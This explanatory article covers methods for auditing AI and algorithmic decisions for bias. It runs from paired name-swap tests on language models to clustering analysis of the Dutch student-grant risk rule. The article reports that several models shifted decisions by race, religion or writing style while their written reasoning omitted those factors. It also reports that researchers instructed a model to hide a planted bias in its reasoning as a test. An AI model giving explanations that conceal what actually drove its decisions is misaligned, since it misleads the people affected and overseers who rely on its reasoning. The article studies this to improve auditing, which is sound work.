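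Whenever a gap appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that employers favoured white candidates over Black ones, so an auditor who looked only for that pattern would have missed the models' racial bias. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's phrases about diversity were the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they removed them.

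More realistic prompts do not always produce more bias. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues, also from 2025, that included job descriptions and locations and found differences of only 1 to 2 points. Most of Karvonen and Marks's own prompts had no job description, which a real employer would probably include, and their results come from about 110 résumés in one field. The results still show that passing a test in one setting is poor evidence that a system will pass in another. An employer should test the exact prompt it uses, and test it again after changing a line.

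The test also needs a prompt under which the model accepts some people. If the model rejects everyone, both versions of each candidate get the same decision, and the result looks perfectly fair. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate when told to be selective, so the researchers had to use an older Claude model in that condition.

Running the pairs revealed disparities that the models' explanations did not. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks found that its reasoning on the 63 résumés where the decision flipped never mentioned race or gender. It justified each decision with ordinary remarks about the candidate. Amina's loan officer could likewise justify a decision by citing her late payment.

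In another test, the researchers left out names and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Colleges also differ in prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

Better evidence came from changing the models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. The researchers took the average vector for texts about white people and the average for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, **u**, associated with race. At every layer of the model, they then replaced each vector **v** with

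**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**

where ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ measures how far **v** points along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. This moves every candidate to the same neutral position on race and leaves the rest of the vector alone. They did the same for gender. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

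The researchers had found the direction using a separate set of made-up cases with no such college affiliations, yet removing it also shrank the gap between colleges. This suggests the models were inferring race from the college. Making this change requires access to a model's internal workings, which most employers who rent a model from its developer don't have.

### Changing several attributes in each decision

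*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running a similar test on every decision, rather than relying on a total over 1,000 pairs, which doesn't help a particular rejected candidate. The method sets a candidate's protected attributes, and any close proxies on the auditor's list, to the values of the advantaged group, then runs the scoring model again. The shift is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), where *s*(*x*) is the original score and *s*(*x*′) is the new one. A negative shift means that those attributes lowered the score. If the change also moves the candidate across the cut-off, the method flags the decision.

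Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so he trained his own models on two public datasets. In one dataset, drawn from US census records, an income above $50,000 stood in for being selected. The model used sex, race and whether a person was over forty, along with education, working hours and type of employer. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and passed after the change.

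Barach's main result is a score of 0.963 for identifying flipped decisions from the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is less impressive than it looks, because a flip is a shift big enough to cross the cut-off, and both come from the same two runs of the model. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the candidates who, by this definition, were wrongly held back. An employer could find all of them by listing the rejections that flipped, which were 0.9% of decisions.

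The change altered 8% of all decisions, and about 7% of all decisions went from acceptance to rejection. Since the model originally accepted fewer than 13% of candidates, more than half of those it accepted would have lost their place. One likely reason is that Barach treats people over forty as the disadvantaged age group, while older workers often earn more. An auditor who sets everyone to the "privileged" value needs to check that the model favours it.

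Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The rest of the gap came through education and working hours, which Barach had classed as merit and left unchanged. The test could not show whether working hours should count as a qualification or as part of what it means to be a woman in the labour market, so someone had to decide.

### The dispute over counterfactual race and sex

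That difficulty is central to a philosophical objection to paired tests. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that such tests treat race as a separate attribute that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. She thinks race can't be separated this way because it consists partly of social facts, such as where people live, how institutions have treated their families and what others assume about them. She and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar case about sex and causal models in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

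Their argument creates a dilemma for the auditor. If she changes Amina's ethnicity and keeps everything connected with it, it is unclear in what sense the new applicant belongs to another group. If she changes the connected features as well, she is changing more than one attribute. Suppose a new name raises Amina's score by 3 points, and a new name and postcode together raise it by 11. Statistics cannot settle which number is the effect of Amina's ethnicity. That depends on whether it is fair for the bank to hold her postcode against her, which the test was meant to help decide.

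The usual reply is that the test changes only how the decision-maker perceives the person. James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed this idea in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). When Bertrand and Mullainathan replaced white-sounding names with Black-sounding ones on résumés, fewer employers called. This comparison doesn't require anyone to imagine Emily as a Black woman with the same life. The reply is even stronger for a language model, because its only information about the person is the text, which the auditor fully controls.

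This reply justifies the measurement. If the bank's model flips 60 decisions one way and 30 the other, the names caused the difference, whatever race turns out to be. But the reply supports a narrower conclusion than auditors usually draw, because a name can suggest class, age or immigrant background as well as ethnicity. In a survey published in 2017, the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that Americans were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Testers who choose names that everyone recognises may therefore also be testing reactions to poverty.

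Using many names from different social backgrounds helps to separate race from class. Karvonen and Marks's changes to the models' internals also help, since the results suggest that names and colleges affect decisions through something the models associate with race. But they derived the direction they used to represent race from all the average differences between texts about Black and white people, so if the models associate race with class, that direction partly represents class too. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect this overlap.

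Their objection matters most when a test finds nothing. A gap between two names is evidence of a problem even if nobody can say which part of the signal caused it. But if changing the name makes no difference, the bank has learned only that names don't affect its model's output. The model may still give Amina a lower score because of her postcode, her type of job or the age of her credit history, all of which the test held constant. A bank that reported this result as proof of equal treatment would be assuming that none of those things is related to ethnicity.

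### What a name swap leaves out

Language can reveal a person's background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without stating the speaker's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of these speakers, compared with 23% of the others. The models were older ones, but an auditor who writes every test message in standard English and changes only the name still can't find this kind of bias.

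Testing dialect is also harder than swapping names, because the auditor has to rewrite a whole message without changing its meaning, and the two versions may differ in tone or clarity as well as dialect. Replaying real messages with different names doesn't avoid this problem, because a message that a Black user wrote in dialect keeps the same wording when the auditor attaches a white name, and any effect of that wording cancels out of the comparison.

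Changing the name also misses disparities that come from the topic. Suppose a chatbot gives worse advice on menopause than on hair loss in men. Women will on average get worse answers, but replaying a question about menopause under the name Anthony will produce an equally poor answer, so the net score will be zero. To find this disparity, an auditor would have to compare the quality of answers across the questions that different groups actually ask, which again requires pooling many people's results.

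OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that many users never share their names and that other information about them probably affects the answers too. The study mainly covered English and names common in the United States. ChatGPT's memory can also hold details about a user's work or family, which may affect the answers more than a first name does. An auditor can add such details to a paired test, or have a language model propose attributes to change, but must again decide what else should change with each one.

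Later turns of a conversation are harder still to test, because the two versions stop being comparable. If Ashley receives classroom activities, her next question may be about looking after a group of four-year-olds, which would make no sense in Anthony's conversation, where the chatbot has just given him five circuits to build. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message, which often makes sense by itself. An auditor could use another language model to play both users and let the conversations run. But if that model also behaves differently when its name is Ashley, the auditor would have to work out which model produced the difference.

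## Having a language model propose which biases to test

A paired test finds a bias only if somebody has thought to test for it. Amina's bank could swap names, ages and sexes without learning that its model gives lower scores to people who write casually. The bank's auditors would probably start with the attributes that discrimination law protects, which don't include writing style.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a program that uses a language model to propose attributes that might sway a decision, then runs a paired test on each. It reports only attributes that change decisions without appearing as a reason in the tested model's written reasoning, because a person checking that reasoning would miss them.

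### How the search works

The program sorts the applications into ten clusters with similar content and takes three from each. The clusters only provide a varied sample, whereas other methods cluster real decisions to find groups that fare badly. OpenAI's o3 model reads the 30 applications and suggests attributes that a biased person might use without admitting it. It sees none of the tested model's decisions, so its suggestions are guesses. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing or reversing it.

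A second model follows these instructions to write two versions of each application. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision, and the program drops the attribute if fewer than three quarters of the sampled pairs pass. The program also drops any attribute that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.

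The program then tests the remaining attributes, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage, and applies McNemar's test to the decisions that flip. Testing many attributes produces some chance findings, so the program divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of attributes (a Bonferroni correction). With 100 attributes, the threshold for each would be 0.0005.

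Looking at the results after every stage gives chance extra opportunities too. To allow for this, the program borrows a rule from clinical trials, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which sets the threshold at each stage to

α(*t*) = 2[1 − Φ(*z*/√*t*)]

Here *t* is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the score an attribute needs at the end, which is 3.48 for a threshold of 0.0005. Halfway through, the threshold is about one in a million, so only a very clear effect ends the test early. The program also stops testing an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, and the whole study cost about $5,000.

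At each stage, another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor in more than 30% of these decisions, the program discards the attribute. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it as a factor.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks's study, and the other two sets were synthetic. The search found 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Six of them show the variety:

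| Attribute favoured | Task and model | Effect (points) | Flipped decisions citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring, QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Error-free English | Loans, Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

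In the religion test, the two versions differed only in one sentence about the applicant's faith. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the first version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the second, which had the same debt and income, saying that good credit outweighed the concern. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

Across the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, all 22 gender effects favoured women, and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. These counts exaggerate the amount of evidence, because the program often tested one attribute in several ways. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring accounts for four of the 22. The hiring task used only a software engineering job, so it can't show whether the models would favour women applying for nursing jobs.

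Seventeen of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but the published intervals are probably too wide. They come from the Agresti–Caffo formula, which is meant for two separate groups and ignores the pairing. The interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7 points, although the paired test gives a p-value of about one in a million.

The Spanish result is harder to interpret. QwQ-32B might be responding to the language skill itself or to the candidate's apparent ethnicity. A follow-up tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models. French added at most 2 points and German at most 1, while Mandarin added 5.5 in one model but no more than 2.5 in the others. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but Spanish is also probably the most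 useful of the four languages to an American employer. None of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the follow-up left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the main search had found the Spanish effect.

### Why reading the explanations is not enough

In one loan application, a janitor reported earning $156,564 a year. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When the text described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. A reviewer would find either explanation sensible on its own and would notice the problem only by comparing the two decisions, which nobody at a real bank would have reason to do.

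Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve this. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had that training. On the loan task, the search found three unmentioned effects in each.

A model can also be biased on an attribute that its explanations mention. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up race in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the program dropped race for Grok before measuring any effect. It reported no hidden biases for Grok in admissions, but this doesn't show whether Grok treats minority applicants differently.

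Anyone looking for disparities should therefore keep the attributes that the program discards because the model mentions them. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, several times more than anything in the table, but the program filtered it out because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. An immigrant who lost an interview over their English would have lost it whether or not the model mentioned the reason, and probably wouldn't have seen the reasoning.

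### Weak points of the method

Some attributes are hard to change without changing something else. To make a candidate look older, the editing model added jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave him more experience. No pair in the sample passed the quality check, so that test of age never ran, even though age is a protected attribute. The check removed 42% of all proposed attributes and 65% of those for hiring. An attribute may therefore be missing from the results only because the editing model couldn't isolate it.

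Other flawed edits got through. In the published example of formal writing, the casual applicant wants a vacation to relax and have a great time, while the formal one wants to take his family and create lasting memories. The mention of family, rather than the formal tone, may have affected the model's output. The Spanish example similarly added both knowledge of Spanish and experience translating documents.

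The edits can also produce unlikely people, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the odd combination rather than to the religion. A bank that used its own applications would avoid the problem with the janitor's income, which came from the synthetic data, but its edits could still produce unlikely combinations.

The proposing model can itself overlook biases. o3's instructions included looking for protected attributes, so its suggestions of gender and race are unsurprising. Its suggestions also vary between runs. In five repeats of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B, the program found an effect of gender every time, of formal writing and good English four times, and of minority ethnicity only twice.

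Letting the proposing model learn from test results could help. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, did this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Their proposing model receives sample answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score. The program tests the suggestions, keeps the best and prompts the model for variations. In one run, a sample answer contained a typo, so the model first suggested spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. Two rounds later it suggested extra spaces between words, which raised the score and which few people would have thought to list. Wang and colleagues also had three different models do the final edits, so that one model's editing habits were less likely to explain a result.

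To check that their search could find a known bias, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or reject applicants with a given attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. The search caught 34 of 40 such biases. But they told the model to "always" approve or reject these applicants, a far stronger bias than a 3-point preference. They estimated that a typical test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4 to 5 points, so the search probably missed many smaller ones.

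In this study, "bias" means any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute, whether or not it is unfair. A preference for formal writing creates a disparity between ethnic groups only if the groups differ in how formally they write, which the study didn't measure. Suppose formality adds 4.4 percentage points to anyone's chance of approval, and 60% of majority applicants write formally compared with 40% of Amina's group. The gap between the groups would be 0.2 × 4.4, or about 0.9 points. A bank would then have to find out whether formal writers repay more often, which it can't learn from the search.

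### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced all seven tested, and later audits suggest that at least the effects of names have changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 24,024 pairs of résumés with Black and white names on each of 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Later models favoured Black names by up to 3 points or showed no clear difference, and most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender. The models answered in one word without reasoning, so the audit can't show what their explanations would have left out.

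Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned group comparisons was significant after correction. In shortlisting decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out anything much above half a point. But the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had found that gaps could appear once a prompt included realistic details about the employer.

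Both audits signalled race and gender through names. They didn't vary formality, grammar or Spanish, so they can't show whether those effects have also faded.

### Finding differences in wording

A model that makes even-handed decisions may still write about people in stereotypes. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten audit tools on ten models. When the models chose between equally good candidates, they tended to choose women. When they invented characters or interpreted ambiguous pronouns, they followed traditional gender stereotypes. An employer that has tested only its model's shortlists therefore can't assume that the model describes candidates fairly.

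Biased wording is hard to detect with a fixed list of offensive or stereotyped terms, because a word like "inspiring" is harmless in any one text. It becomes a problem if a model keeps using it for disabled people when it would call others "reliable". Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, look for such patterns by comparing many generated texts. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for stories in Spanish, using pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the character. In one pair, the first prompt described Ana, who has a work meeting, as a blind person, and the second described her as a person with glasses.

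The method reduces each word to its dictionary form and groups phrases that share the same main words in any order, so that "faced obstacles" and "obstacles she had faced" count together. It then scores each group of phrases *w* by comparing how often it appears in the two sets of stories:

BiasScore(*w*) = log [P(*w* | disability stories) / P(*w* | control stories)]

A score of zero means the phrase is equally common in both sets of stories. "Became an inspiration" scored 1.57, which means it was nearly five times as common in the disability stories, assuming natural logarithms. "Anyone can overcome" scored 3.38. Phrases about sharing laughter (−0.97) and enjoying the scenery (−0.57) were more common in the control stories.

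The method adds up the scores within three-sentence passages so that experts can read the most extreme passages in context. In the top-scoring passage, Ana proves that anyone can overcome obstacles with determination and the right support. One of the lowest-scoring passages describes a wheelchair user enjoying a park, which shows that the model could also write about disability without turning it into a lesson.

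OpenAI's search for "axes of difference" in ChatGPT's responses relied on a language model to identify what had changed. Counting phrases isn't limited by what that model can detect, but it can miss differences in plot or tone that don't depend on repeated words. People still have to choose which groups to compare and which situations to write about.

The study was a proof of concept with one model, and it reports no ratings by outside experts. The researchers ignored scores between −0.5 and 0.5, a cut-off roughly equal to the standard deviation of scores when they split the stories at random. If those random scores follow a bell curve, about a third of phrases would pass by chance, so a single high-scoring phrase is weak evidence. Some differences are also expected. The researchers removed terms that directly name a disability and let experts exclude others, such as "cane" or "sign language".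 But "inclusive and accessible" remained and tied for the highest score in the top passage, although a story about a blind woman at work might reasonably mention accessibility.

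## Clustering decisions to find groups that fare worse

Arcuschin and colleagues could edit applications and run each model on them again, but many auditors have only a file of past decisions, with no access to the system and no column for ethnicity. They can still sort the people in the file into groups with similar characteristics, find the group that fared worst and try to learn who belongs to it. Amina's bank might discover that it refuses 70% of applicants who live in certain postcodes and have short job histories. The bank could not tell from the file that most of them share Amina's ethnicity, but it would know which refusals to investigate.

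### How the algorithm works

Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya published a method for this in 2021, called Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering (HBAC), to find users whom recommendation systems serve badly. Holstege and colleagues extended it for their audit of the Dutch student-grant algorithm. Their version has six steps:

1. Choose a bias measure, which gives each person a number, such as 1 if the bank refused them and 0 if it didn't.
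2. Set aside some of the records for testing. The Dutch audit set aside 20%.
3. Put everyone else in one cluster.
4. Take the cluster in which the measure varies most, skipping any cluster already tried, and split it in two by people's characteristics.
5. Keep the split if both halves are large enough, and go back to step 4 until no cluster is left to try.
6. Assign each person in the test records to the nearest cluster, and compare each cluster's average with the average of everyone outside it.

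The variation in step 4 is the standard deviation. For a yes/no measure it equals √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the share of people with a 1, so it is highest when *p* is 50%. A cluster where the bank refuses half the applicants may contain one group that it nearly always refuses and another that it nearly always approves, so it is a sensible cluster to split.

The split uses only people's characteristics, not the decisions about them. If the characteristics are categories, such as type of job, *k*-modes clustering makes the split. Each half has a typical person with the most common value of every characteristic in that half, and everyone joins the half whose typical person they differ from on the fewest characteristics. The two halves may therefore have the same refusal rate. The published procedure also requires one half to have an average at least as high as the original cluster's, but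 this never prevents a split because the original average always lies between the two new ones.

The City of Amsterdam tried a version that includes an algorithm's errors among the characteristics used to form clusters, which draws the clusters towards people the algorithm got wrong. If the errors are weighted too heavily, however, the people in a cluster have little else in common, and the auditor can't describe who they are. The city's researchers found the largest disparities in real data with *k*-means, a standard method that groups people around averages. But methods that detect densely packed data points did better on artificial data in which the researchers had planted clusters of errors. Only the artificial data had known correct clusters, so the case for using *k*-means in real audits is weaker than the real-data results suggest.

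### Why the test needs fresh records

Suppose a bank decides 1,000 applications by tossing a coin, and an auditor divides the applicants into 20 clusters of 50. The bank will refuse about 25 people in the average cluster, but typically about 32, or 64%, in the worst one. The auditor could describe the people in that cluster, perhaps as renters in their thirties with two children, and would seem to have found a group that fares worse. But the bank would refuse only about 25 of 50 new applicants who fit the description. Testing the cluster on the original records can falsely indicate bias, because those are the records in which it stood out by chance.

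Holstege and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data. They created 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 people in five groups, and gave everyone a bias measure that was unrelated to their group. The clusters differed substantially in the records HBAC used to build them, but the differences disappeared in fresh records. When they added a real difference, the test on fresh records still detected it, though slightly less often.

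Testing more clusters also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Holstege and colleagues therefore apply the same Bonferroni correction as Arcuschin and colleagues. In the simulations, the correction kept false alarms at or below 5% but made real differences harder to detect.

The researchers also trained a model on outcomes that were equally common in every group. Its predictions still differed between clusters because it had picked up chance patterns in the training data, and these differences were often significant in an ordinary test, even on fresh records. A permutation test avoids this problem by repeatedly shuffling the true outcomes among people to see how large the differences become when outcomes are unrelated to anyone's characteristics. But it needs the true outcomes, which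 an auditor often lacks.

### The Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a scoring rule to help decide which students to check for misuse of a grant for living away from home. Some students claimed the grant while still living with their parents. The rule gave each student a score of

*R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃)

where *R*₁ depends on the type of education and *R*₂, which ranges from 5 to 120, on age and distance from the parents' address. *R*₃ adds up to 30 points for some older students, depending partly on how long they have lived away. A score of 60 or more meant "high risk". Before any such addition, students aged 21 or 22 received these scores:

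| Distance to parents | Lower vocational (× 1.2) | Upper vocational (× 1.1) | Higher professional (× 1.0) | University (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |

A vocational student living 7 km from home was therefore high risk, while a university student of the same age at the same distance was not. DUO staff then went through the lists by hand and chose whom to visit.

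In 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misuse by DUO, 367 of whom had a migration background. DUO asked the non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate, but neither had data on students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) notes that DUO had checked the rule for direct discrimination in 2019 and found none. DUO seems not to have considered indirect discrimination. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, lawyers, journalists or campaigners had warned DUO about them.

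Holstege and colleagues later applied HBAC to the students who received the grant in 2014. They used the high-risk rating as their bias measure, because DUO had established whether the grant was proper for only 3,179 students. They left out 34,050 students whom the rule had not scored, mostly because it lacked a parental address, and clustered the other 214,599 by education, age and distance. HBAC returned three clusters:

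| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| High-risk rating | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Typical members | University students living far from their parents | Students in higher professional education | Vocational students living near their parents |
| Non-European migration background (estimated) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

In the test records, the rule rated 49.5% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14.0% of all other students. Cluster 2 differed from the rest by only 2 percentage points, yet chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a million tries. With 42,920 students in the test records, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the gap is more informative than the *p*-value.

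### Where the figures on migration came from

HBAC produced the first three rows of that table, but the last row required outside data. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's files to its own records of where students and their parents were born. It gave the auditors totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and published nothing on groups of fewer than ten, so nobody at DUO or Algorithm Audit learned any individual student's origin.

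The four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands make 160 combinations. For each one, the statistics gave the share of students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. If combination *j* has *n*ⱼ students and a share *q*ⱼ, the share for a whole cluster is

Σ *n*ⱼ*q*ⱼ / Σ *n*ⱼ

summed over the combinations in that cluster. A cluster made up of 1,000 students at 60% and 3,000 at 20% would come to 1,200 out of 4,000, or 30%. Holstege and colleagues call their results estimates, but HBAC puts everyone with the same combination in the same cluster, so rounding should be the main source of error.

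The same statistics allowed a direct comparison without clusters. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) found that in 2014 the rule rated students with a non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024) told parliament that the distortion seemed even stronger than an earlier study by the accounting firm PwC had suggested. PwC had no data on students' origins. The ministry had reported two months before that PwC looked instead at neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background.

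### How much the clusters prove

The match between cluster 3 and the disadvantaged group is encouraging but a weak test of the method. HBAC grouped students by education, age and distance, the same inputs the rule used to score them. Any sensible grouping on those inputs would produce clusters with different scores, so a significant result was almost certain.

Anyone who has the score table can also do better than HBAC without any clustering. Before *R*₃, exactly half of the 160 combinations score 60 or more. Every student under 25 living within a kilometre of their parents was high risk, and no student living more than 20 km away could be. The clusters only approximate this rule. A perfect reconstruction would have one group at 100% and another at 0%, but cluster 3 is at 50%, and cluster 2 contains more than half of all the high-risk students.

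Algorithm Audit defends the tool on the grounds that HBAC found some of the groups the rule targeted without being given the rule. This would be useful to an auditor who has a vendor's decisions but not its code. With only three inputs, though, the auditor could get much the same information from a table of high-risk rates by education and distance. Clustering should help more when a system uses fifty inputs and the worst-treated people share an unusual combination of them. The Dutch data can't show how well it would work in that case. A harder test would cluster people on characteristics the system did not use, or plant a disparity in realistic records and check whether HBAC finds it.

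The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same 214,599 students, Algorithm Audit required at least 25,000 students per cluster. It again got three clusters, with 3%, 21% and 53% of students rated high risk. But the 53% cluster contained only upper vocational students. Students in lower vocational education, who had the highest multiplier and 63% of whom had a non-European background, were all in other clusters. An auditor with only that result might have looked into the wrong part of vocational education. With a minimum size in the thousands, HBAC also can't isolate a disadvantaged group of a few hundred people.

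Without the national statistics, the auditors would have known only that the rule gave higher scores to vocational students who lived near their parents. They might have guessed that this was linked to migration, but such guesses can be wrong. For example, students over 25 more often had a non-European background, but the rule gave older students lower scores, so its use of age reduced the disparity. Its use of education and distance increased the disparity by more.

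Even with the statistics, the clusters understate the disparity. The figures in the table imply that, if the rule had treated everyone within a cluster alike, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.5 times as likely as other students to get a high-risk rating. The direct comparison with students of Dutch origin found that they were 2.0 times as likely. Cluster 3 included only a minority of the students with a non-European background, and most of its members had other backgrounds.

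### What the clusters left out

Leaving out the unscored students lowered the share with a non-European background from 22% in the whole 2014 population to about 19% across the three clusters. This implies that roughly 40% of the excluded students had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit explains that DUO more often lacked a parental address for refugees and other immigrants.

In 2019, the result depended on whether students without a risk score were counted. The grant then went mainly to vocational students. Among students with a score, HBAC found two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46% and 17% and estimated non-European shares of 36% and 14%, a disparity similar to the one in 2014. When Algorithm Audit counted every student, those with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, apparently because so many of them had no score.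 Both results are correct, because the rule ranked students with a non-European background higher among those it scored but left many others with that background off the list.

A larger disparity arose after the scoring. In 2014, DUO staff selected students with a non-European background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The ratio was 5.5 among students in the high-risk categories and 1.8 among low-risk students. Clustering on the risk rating could not have found this disparity, because staff treated students with the same rating differently. Running HBAC again with "selected for a visit" as the bias measure might have shown part of it.

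Algorithm Audit had found part of it earlier with simple tables and no data on origins. Students registered in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. The likely cause was that staff had instructions to look for students living close to their parents, which counted distance a second time. The auditors found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced.

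These figures don't show whether the checks were justified. DUO's process found misuse in 39% of the 2014 cases it checked, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. But that sample included only 387 students, with about 14 cases of misuse, and a second sample in 2017 included 293 students. Algorithm Audit concluded that the two samples gave some support for using distance as a criterion, but not enough for using education or age. The samples were also too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another. According to the trade publication Computable, the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and judged the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful. By then the government had accepted that indirect discrimination had taken place, and it apologised and announced compensation.

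Algorithm Audit presents HBAC as a starting point for this kind of judgement. In another case, it ran the tool on a model that classifies tweets as disinformation and put the resulting questions to four academics and two civil society organisations. They decided that the risk of discrimination through proxies was low and that the differences could be justified under certain conditions. So a cluster that fares worse may be harmless, but people who know the case have to decide whether it is.

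### Protecting a worst-off group without identifying it

Some researchers skip the search and train the model to do reasonably well for every sizeable group, whoever its members are. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues do this with distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the data. Their method minimises the highest average error that anyone could produce by giving some people in the data more weight and others less, within a limit:

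min over *θ* of max over *Q* of E_Q[ℓ(*θ*)], with *D*(*Q*, *P*) ≤ *r*

Here *θ* is the model, ℓ is its error on a person, *P* is the original data, *Q* is the reweighted data and *D* is the chi-squared distance between the two. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a share α of the data gives a distance of 1/α − 1, so a limit of *r* = 9 covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data. The method doesn't identify these groups, but the error for each of them is at most the worst-case error, so reducing the worst-case error lowers the upper bound for every group.

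This approach can concentrate on people who have nothing in common except high errors, such as those with wrong entries in their files. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid this in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) by training a second model to choose the weights. That model can raise the weights only for people it can distinguish by their characteristics and outcomes. Scattered mistakes follow no pattern, so they get less weight. The two models train against each other, with the second putting more weight on people with high errors and the first reducing those errors.

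Both methods require each person's true outcome to calculate the errors, whereas HBAC can work with decisions alone. A lender would have to train on people who received loans, so refused applicants like Amina would not be in the data. Neither method would have helped with DUO's rule, because officials wrote it by hand. The methods also don't identify which groups are disadvantaged, so a bank that used one might treat Amina's group better without learning whether it had been treating them badly.

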